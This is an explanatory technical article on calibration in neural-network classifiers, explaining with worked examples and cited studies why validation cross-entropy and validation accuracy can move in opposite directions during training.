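# Calibration of neural-network classifiers and why validation cross-entropy can diverge from validation accuracy

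## What do accuracy, cross-entropy and calibration measure?

A neural-network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail, or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. Besides picking a class, it outputs a probability for every class. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match actual frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 70% of the emails it gives a 70% chance of being spam are spam. Developers usually track accuracy and cross-entropy during training. Accuracy is the share of examples the classifier gets right, while cross-entropy (also called log loss or negative log-likelihood) scores its probabilities. The two often improve together, but one can improve while the other worsens, and calibration explains much of this divergence.

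### From raw scores to probabilities

The last layer of the network produces one raw number per class, called a logit. A logit can be any size and can be negative, so it is not yet a probability. The softmax function, which Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, credits to a 1990 paper by Bridle, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, and the sum runs over all the classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, because it cancels. Multiplying them does change the result: logits of 4, 2 and 0 give 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The classes keep their order, but the first now has a much larger share. (Temperature scaling, a common repair for miscalibrated networks, works by dividing all logits by one number.)

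### Training, validation and test sets

Developers divide their labelled examples into three sets. An algorithm adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to lower a loss on the training set, often over many passes, called epochs. A large network can memorise these examples, so its results on them are a poor guide to its results on new ones. Vasilev and D’yakonov (2023) note in *Calibration of Neural Networks* that a network's outputs also follow a different distribution on its training data than on unseen data, which makes the training set unsuitable for checking probabilities.

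Developers keep the validation set out of training and use it to choose between designs and settings and to decide when to stop training. A score used to select a model is no longer a fair estimate of how the model will perform in real use, so Cho insists on a separate test set for the final figure.

One of the choices is which version of the network to keep. Training software saves copies of the network, called checkpoints, perhaps one per epoch. Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint that scores best on a chosen validation measure. The choice of measure matters because sensible measures can favor different checkpoints.

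### What each measure counts

For n examples, where yᵢ is the true class of example i and ŷᵢ is the class with the highest predicted probability,

accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 when the two classes match and 0 otherwise. Error is one minus accuracy. In a two-class task, a correct answer with probability 0.51 counts as much as one with probability 0.99. Accuracy can change only when the top class of some example changes, so doubling every logit, as above, doesn't affect it.

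Accuracy is also noisy on small sets. A classifier with 90% accuracy on 5,000 validation examples has a 99% confidence interval of about ±1.1 percentage points, by the standard formula that Cho gives.

Cross-entropy looks at the probability of the true class, pᵢ(yᵢ), and averages minus its natural logarithm:

cross-entropy = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ(yᵢ)

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. A third measure, the Brier score, takes the squared distance between the whole list of probabilities and the true label, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

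Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢ(k) − 1[yᵢ = k])²

In this form it runs from 0 to 2. Some authors halve it or divide it by the number of classes, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable. For a two-class task the penalties on a single example look like this:

| Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy (nats) | Brier score | Top class correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.02 | yes |
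| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 | tie |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 1.62 | no |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 1.96 | no |

When a prediction is already wrong, lowering the probability of the true class from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the cross-entropy penalty but doesn't change accuracy. If a classifier gets 95 of 100 examples right, with probability 0.9 on the true class, and 5 wrong, with probability 0.1 on it, the average cross-entropy is 0.215. If it becomes more confident in the same 5 mistakes, leaving only 0.01 for the true class, accuracy is still 95%, but the average cross-entropy rises to 0.330, and those 5 examples account for about 70% of it. The Brier score rises much less, from 0.100 to 0.117.

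This sensitivity has no upper limit. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) warn in their survey, *Classifier Calibration*, that a single example with probability zero on its true class makes the cross-entropy infinite. Whether that is a defect depends on the use. In *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, Ferrer (2022) regards it as a virtue where extreme errors have extreme consequences. She argues that a system that sometimes reports a zero probability of tumour for a patient who has one probably should not be used at all. For someone who only wants to know how often the top class is right, it is a drawback, because a handful of examples can determine the shape of the whole cross-entropy curve.

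### Why networks train on cross-entropy

Even when accuracy is the goal, training on it directly is impractical. Training algorithms use the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Cho points out that the number of errors is piecewise constant in the parameters. A tiny change almost never alters which class the model ranks highest, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the algorithm no information about how to adjust the parameters.

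Cross-entropy has a useful gradient at every point. With softmax, its derivative with respect to the true class's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability of that class, and its derivative with respect to any other logit is that class's probability. An example with 0.6 on the true class is usually classified correctly, but the derivative there is −0.4, so training keeps raising the true class's logit. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the loss as falling smoothly, "instead of only changing at the decision boundary". The gradient shrinks as p approaches 1 but never reaches zero, because no finite logits give a probability of exactly 1.

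The other reason is that cross-entropy is a proper loss, which means its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. If the true class probabilities are q, and ℓ(p, q) is the expected loss from predicting p, then ℓ(q, q) ≤ ℓ(p, q) for every p. The loss is strictly proper if only p = q reaches the minimum. Cross-entropy and the Brier score are both strictly proper.

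Average cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, even though the loss on each input depends only on the probability given to the correct class. Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate the apparent problem with the predictions (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which receive the same penalty on an input of class 1. The difference appears when the loss is averaged over a population. If the true probabilities are (0.8, 0.2, 0), class 2 occurs a fifth of the time, and predicting those probabilities gives an average loss of 0.500 nats, compared with 0.639 for (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Overstating the leading class also increases the average loss, to 0.929 nats for (0.99, 0.01, 0).

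Accuracy is 80% for all of these predictions. Ferrer therefore classes accuracy as proper but not strictly proper, because the true probabilities achieve the best possible accuracy, but so does any other prediction with the same top class. Some texts, including Valdenegro-Toro's *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), say that accuracy is not proper. The disagreement is about terminology, since Valdenegro-Toro's definition of "proper" requires a unique minimum.

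However, properness concerns expected loss over a population, and a network is trained on a finite sample. When every training input appears once with one label, the training loss approaches its minimum as the predicted probability of each recorded label approaches one, however uncertain the labels of such inputs really are.

The figure of 0.500 nats above is an entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities q is H(q) = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ. It measures how uncertain the outcome is, and ranges from zero, when one class has probability one, to ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. It is also the lowest possible average cross-entropy when q is the truth, so even a perfect model has a positive loss if the outcome is uncertain. Ferrer shows that a system that ignores its input and always outputs the class frequencies has a cross-entropy equal to the entropy of those frequencies. With ten equally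 common classes, that is ln 10, or 2.303 nats, and a validation loss above it means that the model's probabilities are worse than that system's.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability that a model gives to its top class, p̂ = maxₖ p(k). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

P(ŷ = y | p̂ = c) = c for every c between 0 and 1

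so that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Nobody can judge this from one prediction. Weather forecasters met the problem first, and Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. In the group with stated chances of 40 to 49%, rain followed 8 times out of 15, or 53%, so those forecasts were somewhat too low.

A model is overconfident at level c when P(ŷ = y | p̂ = c) < c, and underconfident when this probability is greater than c. Valdenegro-Toro notes that one model can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. The usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence.

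With more than two classes, a stricter definition of calibration applies to the whole list of predicted probabilities. Among all inputs that receive the list v, the share belonging to each class k must be vₖ. A model can be calibrated for its top class but fail this definition if it divides the remaining probability incorrectly among the other classes.

Calibration matters most to people who act on the probabilities. Suppose deleting an ordinary email is four times as bad as letting a spam email through. The best rule is then to delete an email only when its probability of being spam exceeds 4/(4+1), or 0.8. Silva Filho and colleagues stress that such thresholds hold only for calibrated outputs.

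The calibration of neural networks has varied with how people train them. Guo and colleagues cite a 2005 study that found networks were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks, and show that the more accurate networks of 2017 were overconfident. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) reports that large models trained on their data only once are often well calibrated, but that miscalibration tends to return when developers train for many epochs or fine-tune a model for a particular task.

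### Accurate, calibrated, or both

The table uses a made-up set of 800 emails, 320 of them spam. One filter labels 300 emails as spam, 270 of them correctly, and 500 as ordinary, 450 of them correctly, so it is 90% accurate in each group. The first three rows use these labels with different confidence levels. The last row is a predictor that ignores the email and always outputs the class frequencies, 60% ordinary and 40% spam.

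| Predictor | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Brier score | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, confidence always 0.9 | 90% | 0.325 | 0.180 | yes |
| Filter, confidence always 0.99 | 90% | 0.470 | 0.196 | no |
| Filter, confidence always 0.999 | 90% | 0.692 | 0.200 | no |
| Class frequencies | 60% | 0.673 | 0.480 | yes |

The constant predictor is perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting mail, yet it has a lower cross-entropy than the filter at 0.999, which sorts mail usefully. The Brier score ranks the filter as better, as most people would, because it limits the penalty for a confident mistake.

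A classifier close to the constant predictor can have a nearly perfect ECE on a real benchmark. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) took an image classifier with 85.14% accuracy on 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes. They replaced its confidence on every image with its overall accuracy on a separate set of images, and divided the remaining probability equally among the other 999 classes. The top class for each image stayed the same, so accuracy did too. ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, but cross-entropy more than doubled, from 0.65 to 1.45, because the model's outputs no longer distinguished easy images from hard ones.

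Recalibration can also reduce accuracy. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a published recalibration method on seven image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the method removed over 90% of the measured calibration error, but average accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%.

### Two curves that disagree

Suppose two rows of the email table are successive checkpoints of one training run. If the class-frequency predictor comes first and the filter at 0.999 second, accuracy rises from 60% to 90% while the loss gets slightly worse. In the opposite order, accuracy falls from 90% to 60% while the loss improves slightly. The example is artificial, but it shows that the definitions allow accuracy and loss to disagree in either direction.

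Guo and colleagues observed the first form while training a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. At epoch 250 they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, and both loss and error dropped immediately. Afterwards the loss on held-out images rose gradually while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The lowest validation loss and the lowest validation error came at different epochs, so early stopping would have kept a different network depending on which of the two it tracked.

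Guo and colleagues concluded that the network was trading well-modelled probabilities for accuracy. On that reading, a developer who needs only the top class should choose a checkpoint by its error, and one who needs the probabilities should choose by loss. Berta and colleagues dispute the advice to choose by loss. In their experiments, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was a compromise, because some other checkpoints were better calibrated and others separated the classes better.

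## Why does validation loss often rise while accuracy holds or improves?

Validation loss can rise while a network makes fewer mistakes, because each remaining mistake can add more to the loss. Suppose a two-class network gets 90 of 100 validation examples right early in training, with confidence 0.90 on every example, and later gets 92 right with confidence 0.99 on every example. The cross-entropy of each mistake rises from 2.30 to 4.61, which raises the mean loss from about 0.33 to 0.38.

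| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 90 | 92 |
| Confidence on every example | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Loss from right answers (nats) | 0.095 | 0.009 |
| Loss from wrong answers (nats) | 0.230 | 0.368 |
| Validation cross-entropy (nats) | 0.325 | 0.378 |

The loss on each wrong answer is now 4.605 nats instead of 2.303, and this increase outweighs the reduction in loss on the right answers. At this confidence, the network would need 94 right answers to bring its loss below the early figure. The Brier score, which limits the penalty for a confident mistake, improves from 0.180 to 0.157.

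If the later network's confidence had been 0.92, its actual accuracy, its cross-entropy would have been 0.279. So its class predictions improved, and the whole increase in loss comes from its confidence in them.

### A few examples account for the rise

Real training runs show the same split between right and wrong answers. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, for 350 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The average test loss began to climb after they cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 150. The network was becoming more confident on both correctly classified and misclassified images. The loss on the correctly classified images kept falling, so the misclassified ones caused the entire increase.

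Comparing the average loss of misclassified examples across epochs can mislead, because the group changes as training proceeds. If training fixes the easier mistakes first, the average loss of those left over will rise even if no individual loss increases. Venter, Theunissen and Davel (2021), in *Pre-interpolation Loss Behaviour in Neural Networks*, tracked the losses of individual examples instead. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and flagged a validation example as an outlier when its loss was far above most of the others. Examples with extreme losses at the end of training had usually been outliers for most of the run. Most validation examples were never outliers and finished with small losses.

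This also counts against the common explanation that the loss rises because more correct answers become borderline. In a two-class task, the loss on a correct answer is at most 0.693 nats, which limits how much borderline correct answers can raise the average, while the loss on a wrong answer can grow without limit as the model becomes more confident in it.

### Why confidence keeps growing

For two classes, let the margin m of an example be the logit of its true class minus the logit of the other class. The answer is right when m is positive, and the cross-entropy on that example is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Multiplying both logits by a number multiplies m by the same number. The table shows what this does to a right answer with margin 2, to a wrong answer with margin −2, and to a validation set in which 90% of answers are right.

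| Logits multiplied by | Loss, right answer | Loss, wrong answer | Average, 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.413 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.327 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.418 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 8.0003 | 0.800 |

Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the second column describes its training loss, which falls each time the logits grow. The average validation loss falls until the multiplier reaches about 1.1, where confidence equals the 90% accuracy, and then rises. Accuracy is the same in every row.

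Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast this growth happens in a simple case. They considered a linear classifier, trained by gradient descent on the two-class form of cross-entropy, with data that some linear rule can classify perfectly. No finite set of weights minimises the loss on such data, since longer weights always lower it further. After t steps the weights are

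w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, the separator with the widest gap to the nearest training examples. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set, so the direction of the weights converges to ŵ while their length grows logarithmically with training time.

The margin grows logarithmically because the gradient shrinks as the fit improves. On a well-fitted example with margin m, the gradient is roughly proportional to e⁻ᵐ. The margin therefore grows at a rate proportional to e⁻ᵐ, so m grows like ln t, where t is training time. Late in training, examples with larger margins contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the examples nearest the decision boundary determine the final direction of the weights.

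For a linear classifier without an intercept, the direction of the weights determines the predicted class, and their length determines how confident the classifier is. If ŵ misclassifies a validation example, its margin m becomes increasingly negative. When m is very negative, ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) is close to −m, so the loss on that example also grows like ln t. One such example is enough to make the validation loss grow without limit. The training loss shrinks like 1/t, but the gap between the weights' direction and its limit shrinks only like 1/ln t, so accuracy can still improve long after the training loss looks negligible.

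The theorem covers linear classifiers and some restricted cases in which gradient descent trains a single layer of a deeper network. To see whether ordinary networks behave similarly, Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularization, for far longer than most people would:

| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
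|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Validation loss more than doubled while validation error fell unevenly by over a quarter. If nearly all of the final loss came from the 8.9% of images the network got wrong, the average loss on those images was about 13 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the true class. Most of the gain in accuracy came by epoch 400, and the next 3,600 epochs mainly increased the loss per mistake.

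### Updates that only rescale the logits

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, measured how much of late training consists of rescaling the logits. They studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training set and only much later starts to do well on new examples. They defined a direction of "naïve loss minimization" as a change to the weights that lowers the training loss while multiplying every logit, on every input, by the same number greater than one, which leaves every predicted class unchanged.

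In many networks, a simple change to the weights multiplies every logit by the same factor. If a network has L layers and no bias terms, multiplying all its weights by 1 + α typically multiplies its logits by (1 + α)ᴸ. In a three-layer network, making every weight 1% larger makes every logit about 3% larger. This rule doesn't hold exactly for networks with bias terms, but if the last layer is linear, scaling that layer's weights and biases together still multiplies every logit by the same factor.

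Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on tasks such as addition modulo 113. Soon after training accuracy reached 100%, the updates aligned closely with the rescaling direction. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the two rose as high as 0.9, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

They then removed the part of each update that pointed along the current weights. In one of these tasks, the modified network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations, without the usual long delay. This suggests that accuracy can improve without growing confidence. In these experiments, the growth in confidence was holding accuracy back. But the tasks are tiny, with clean labels and an exact rule to discover, so the result may not carry over to photographs.

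Logits don't grow forever in practice, because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding a number much smaller than one ten-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the true class's logit exceeds the others by roughly 16, the computed loss on that example rounds to zero, and so does the gradient for the true class. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026), a later paper on the same numerical problem, points out that higher precision only postpones this rounding, since cross-entropy keeps the logits growing. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) corrected the rounding errors and found a different limit. After memorization, the logits stopped growing where their growth balanced against weight decay (which shrinks the weights a little at every step) and a small constant in Adam, a widely used training algorithm.

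### From the 2017 curves to the calibration generalization gap

Guo and colleagues brought the divergence to wide attention with the CIFAR-100 run in which error kept falling as loss rose. Both were measured on the test set over 500 epochs, with a second cut in the learning rate at epoch 375. The network was a ResNet with stochastic depth, a method that randomly skips layers during training. Networks of this design had an ECE of 12.67% on CIFAR-100, compared with 16.53% for a plain 110-layer ResNet and 4.85% for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s.

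In that run and in Mukhoti and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, the loss started to climb after the learning rate was cut. The smaller steps probably let the network fit its training images much more closely, and rescaling the logits then becomes an easy way to lower the training loss.

*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) examines why the overconfidence appears on new images and not on the training images. The ECE on test data can't exceed the ECE on training data plus the difference between them, which is called the calibration generalization gap. In the paper's experiments, the training ECE was close to zero for many architectures, even when the network was still making many training errors. The calibration gap also stayed below the ordinary generalization gap, the difference between test error and training error.

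The worked example fits this pattern. If the later network has memorised its training set, its training error is zero and its generalization gap is 8 percentage points. Its validation ECE is 0.99 − 0.92, or 7 points. As confidence approaches 1, ECE approaches the validation error, which is 1 minus the accuracy.

Carrell and colleagues observed this in a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained it to tell cars from trucks in synthetic images modelled on CIFAR-10. For about the first thousand batches, the network's ECE was below 5% on both training and test data, although its test error was above 20%. Test ECE then rose while test error kept falling, and by batch 4,032 test ECE was almost as high as test error. Their two general claims are empirical regularities, and they note that neither holds universally.

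### Calibration, curvature and margins

*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, connects calibration to the shape of the training loss. The team trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on CIFAR-10, using five training algorithms at four learning rates each. Throughout training they recorded ECE and sharpness, an estimate of how strongly the loss curves in its steepest direction.

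On the training set, the two moved together, with average correlations ranging from 0.63 for the optimizer Muon to 0.92 for SAM, which is designed to find flat regions of the loss. On the test set, the correlation was at least 0.96 for SAM and for two forms of plain gradient descent. It was only 0.15 for AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and −0.10 for Muon.

Margins explain both the link and its failure. In a two-class task, the curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the true class. The curvature falls from 0.09 at p = 0.9 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so larger margins both flatten the loss and bring training confidence close to 1. Morosini and colleagues proved that when a network classifies every training example correctly, its training ECE lies between Q/K and (K − 1)Q, where K is the number of classes and Q is the average of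 e⁻ᵐ over the training examples. Here m is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit.

A related upper bound on ECE holds on any data, but it is of little use for a test set with confident mistakes. With ten classes, the bound is above 13 if even 1% of images have a margin of −5, although ECE can never exceed 1. This is roughly what happened with Muon, which produced very large training margins and almost no training ECE, while test ECE stayed high.

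Flatness alone doesn't appear to cause good calibration. SAM kept the loss flatter than ordinary gradient descent, but its training ECE peaked at a similar level. In a second experiment, Morosini and colleagues added penalties that encourage margins to hold under small changes to the image, and trained a 20-layer ResNet for 10,000 steps. With Muon, test ECE fell from 0.065 to 0.019 and accuracy rose from 80.3% to 81.7%. With SAM, ECE fell only from 0.020 to 0.017. These experiments used small networks and small images, partly because measuring sharpness takes a lot of computation.

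### When the effect is strong and when it is weak

Repeated passes over a limited data set contribute a great deal to miscalibration. Carrell and colleagues trained one network for 100 epochs on the same 10,000 images and another for equally long on new images throughout. Test ECE rose for the first network but stayed low for the second. A network trained on each example only once can't lower its loss by raising its confidence on examples it has memorised. This is consistent with Berta and colleagues' observation that large models trained on their data only once are often well calibrated.

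Model size, training set size and task difficulty also affect this divergence. Venter and colleagues trained 95 networks on 5,000 MNIST digits, with hidden layers from 7 to 2,000 units wide. As validation loss rose, accuracy fell in the narrowest networks but tended to rise in the wider ones. The divergence was also stronger with smaller training sets and with Fashion-MNIST, which is harder than MNIST.

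Label noise should make the rise steeper, because it limits accuracy but not confidence. Suppose 10% of the labels in a two-class validation set are wrong, and a network always identifies the real class. Its measured accuracy will be 90%, so its loss rises once its confidence passes 0.90, as it did for the email filter. If the training labels are equally noisy, the network can reach a training loss near zero only by memorising the wrong labels, and by then it is far too confident.

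Guo and colleagues increased weight decay, a form of regularization, in a 110-layer ResNet and found that calibration kept improving well past the setting with the best accuracy. They also found that greater depth and width tended to worsen calibration, as did batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values during training.

Strong regularization can overcorrect for overconfidence and make predictions underconfident. One example is mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) warns that strong mixup tends to have this effect and can increase ECE.

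### Are current image models still overconfident?

Accurate networks need not be as overconfident as those researchers studied in 2017. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, evaluated 180 image models from 16 families. Several newer families, including vision transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated on ImageNet than the 2017 networks. Within a family, larger models made fewer mistakes but tended to have slightly higher calibration error.

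The evidence doesn't suggest that larger pretraining datasets explain the improvement, even though most of these models had learned from a large image collection before their final training on ImageNet. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one 50-layer ResNet pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the three versions had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. Longer pretraining made models more accurate and somewhat worse calibrated. The team suspected that architecture was important, but comparing finished models can't establish this because model families differ in many other ways.

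*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three older designs and three newer ones (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT). The newer three were systematically underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. As in 2017, the more accurate model was worse calibrated, but this time its confidence was too low rather than too high. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

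Hekler and colleagues did not separate the possible causes, which include architecture, pretraining, data augmentation and regularization. The ranking also changed on four medical image collections, where both older and newer convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers. Architecture alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will be overconfident.

Measurements from 2026 point in both directions:

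- On brain scans, a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 were both mildly underconfident. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* reports an average fitted temperature of 0.62 (2026), and a value below 1 means that the logits had to grow.
- *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* studied models that match images with text, after developers had adapted them to certain classes. The models were underconfident on those classes and overconfident on new ones (2026).
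- *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* examined methods that adjust CLIP, another image-and-text model, while it is in use. On four variants of ImageNet (2026), one method raised average accuracy from 57.2% to 63.2%, and ECE from 5.0% to 28.5%.

The CLIP result resembles the divergence during training in that accuracy rises while confidence becomes much less reliable, but the logits in the CLIP case don't grow through repeated passes over labelled data. If a model starts out underconfident, moderate logit growth would lower its validation loss.

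### Does a rising validation loss mean overfitting?

Soudry and colleagues write that the rising validation loss in the runs they studied "does not actually represent the model getting worse", and they recommend watching validation error instead. They reject the common interpretation that the network has begun to memorise its training data at the expense of new examples. Guo and colleagues do call the behaviour overfitting, but they mean that the network overfits to the loss without overfitting to the error. The two groups describe the same behaviour but disagree about whether probabilities count as part of performance.

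The later network in the worked example is worse for anyone who uses the probabilities. Suppose a clinic sends every scan with confidence below 0.95 to a doctor. The doctor would see all 100 scans with the early network but none with the later one, so the later network's 8 wrong answers would go through unchecked. A well-calibrated network with a confidence of 0.99 on every scan would make about one error. The later network is still better for someone who needs only the most probable class.

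A developer can't tell from the loss curve alone which situation they are in. In the narrowest networks of Venter and colleagues, loss rose and accuracy fell, as in ordinary overfitting. Checking that accuracy is steady isn't enough either, because a network can get the same number of answers right while becoming worse at distinguishing its likely mistakes from its likely correct answers. To separate this damage from overconfidence alone, the developer has to split the loss into calibration error and refinement error.

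Stopping training when calibration is best can also reduce accuracy. When Mukhoti and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation ECE, its test ECE was lower than the fully trained network's, but its test error was significantly higher.

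## How can validation loss fall while accuracy also falls?

Validation loss can also fall while a network makes more mistakes. This happens when the network becomes less confident in its worst mistakes, and that lowers the loss by more than the new mistakes raise it. The table compares three possible checkpoints of a two-class network on the same 100 validation examples.

| Checkpoint | Predictions | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (nats) | Brier score |
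|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 right and 10 wrong, all at confidence 0.99 | 90% | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| B | 88 right and 12 wrong, all at 0.88 | 88% | 0.367 | 0.211 |
| C | 60 right at 0.99; 25 right and 15 wrong at 0.60 | 85% | 0.271 | 0.188 |

If training moves from A to B, or from A to C, loss and accuracy both fall.

### Where the lower loss comes from

Suppose B repeats A's ten mistakes and makes two more. The loss on each shared mistake drops from 4.61 to 2.12 nats, which lowers the total loss by 24.8 nats. The two new mistakes add 4.2 nats, and the 88 right answers, which B gives with less confidence, add another 10.4. Overall, the loss falls by about 10.3 nats, or 0.103 per example, even though B has a higher loss than A on 90 of the 100 examples.

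The Brier score, which limits the penalty for confident mistakes, gets worse from A to B. B's loss is lower than A's only because B is less confident. If A's confidence had been 0.90 on every example, its loss would have been 0.325, lower than B's but still higher than C's.

C makes the most mistakes, but all of them are among its 40 predictions with confidence 0.60. The clinic sends every scan with confidence below 0.95 to a doctor. With C, the doctor would see those 40 scans, and the other 60 would go through without an error. With A, all 100 would go through, including 10 wrong answers. With B, the doctor would have to see every scan. So C is the most useful of the three to the clinic, even though it is the least useful to someone who needs only the most probable class.

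Accuracy can fall quite far while loss also falls. A network that gave 83 right answers, with a confidence of 0.83 on every example, would have a loss of 0.456, still below A's.

### When the lowest loss gives the wrong answers

In a model with limited flexibility, minimising cross-entropy can reduce accuracy. For example, suppose a classifier has a single weight w and no intercept, and the logit of class 1 exceeds the logit of class 2 by wx. All ten examples are of class 1, with nine at x = 1 and one at x = −20. A positive w gets the nine right and the outlier wrong, and a negative w does the opposite.

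| w | Loss on each of the nine | Loss on the outlier | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.688 | 0.798 | 0.699 | 90% |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | tie |
| −0.06 | 0.724 | 0.263 | 0.678 | 10% |

Each example pushes w in the direction that lowers its own loss, with a force of |x|(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the example's true class. Near w = 0, p is about 0.5, so the nine ordinary examples together push w upwards with a force of 4.5, while the outlier pushes it downwards with a force of 10. Gradient descent therefore moves w past zero until it settles near −0.06, where the average loss is lowest. More training would not restore the accuracy. If the validation set has the same mix of examples, its loss and accuracy change in the same way.

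An intercept would solve this problem, since the model could then raise the score of class 1 everywhere. But it wouldn't help if we added a mirror image of the ten points, with the signs of x reversed and class 2 as the label. The two halves would be symmetric, so the best intercept would be zero and the losses would stay the same.

*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) uses this kind of arrangement to prove that, for any convex loss and any error rate above zero, there are data on which some linear classifier achieves that error rate while the linear classifier with the lowest loss gets almost everything wrong. The result applies to cross-entropy because cross-entropy is convex in the logits.

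The worst case is milder if the good classifier has a clear margin on most examples. For example, suppose the inputs have been scaled to length at most 1, and a linear classifier separates all but 1% of the examples by a margin of at least 0.05. Ben-David and colleagues showed that minimising the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m) for margin m, then gives an error below 21%. They also showed that, for every convex loss, there is data of this kind on which minimising the loss gives an error of at least 10.5%. Changing to another convex loss therefore can't remove the problem, but the choice still matters. The exponential loss has a far worse guarantee when margins are small, while two-class cross-entropy behaves much like the hinge loss.

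A large network has more ways to fit an outlier without fitting the ordinary examples worse. Early in training, it may still behave like a lower-capacity model, before it has learned to treat unusual inputs separately.

### What a low loss guarantees about accuracy

A low enough loss guarantees high accuracy. When the top class is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most 0.5, so each mistake has a loss of at least 0.693 nats. The error rate therefore can't exceed the average loss divided by 0.693. For checkpoints A, B and C, this gives upper limits of 68%, 53% and 39%, while their actual error rates are 10%, 12% and 15%. At this level of loss, the limits are so far above the actual error rates that the error can rise even as the limit falls.

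Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, proved a more general limit that allows for uncertain labels. They compared a classifier with the best possible one. Its excess error is the amount by which its error exceeds the lowest error any classifier could achieve, and its excess loss has the corresponding meaning. For two-class cross-entropy, their theorem gives

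ψ(excess error) ≤ excess loss

ψ(θ) = ((1 + θ)/2) ln(1 + θ) + ((1 − θ)/2) ln(1 − θ)

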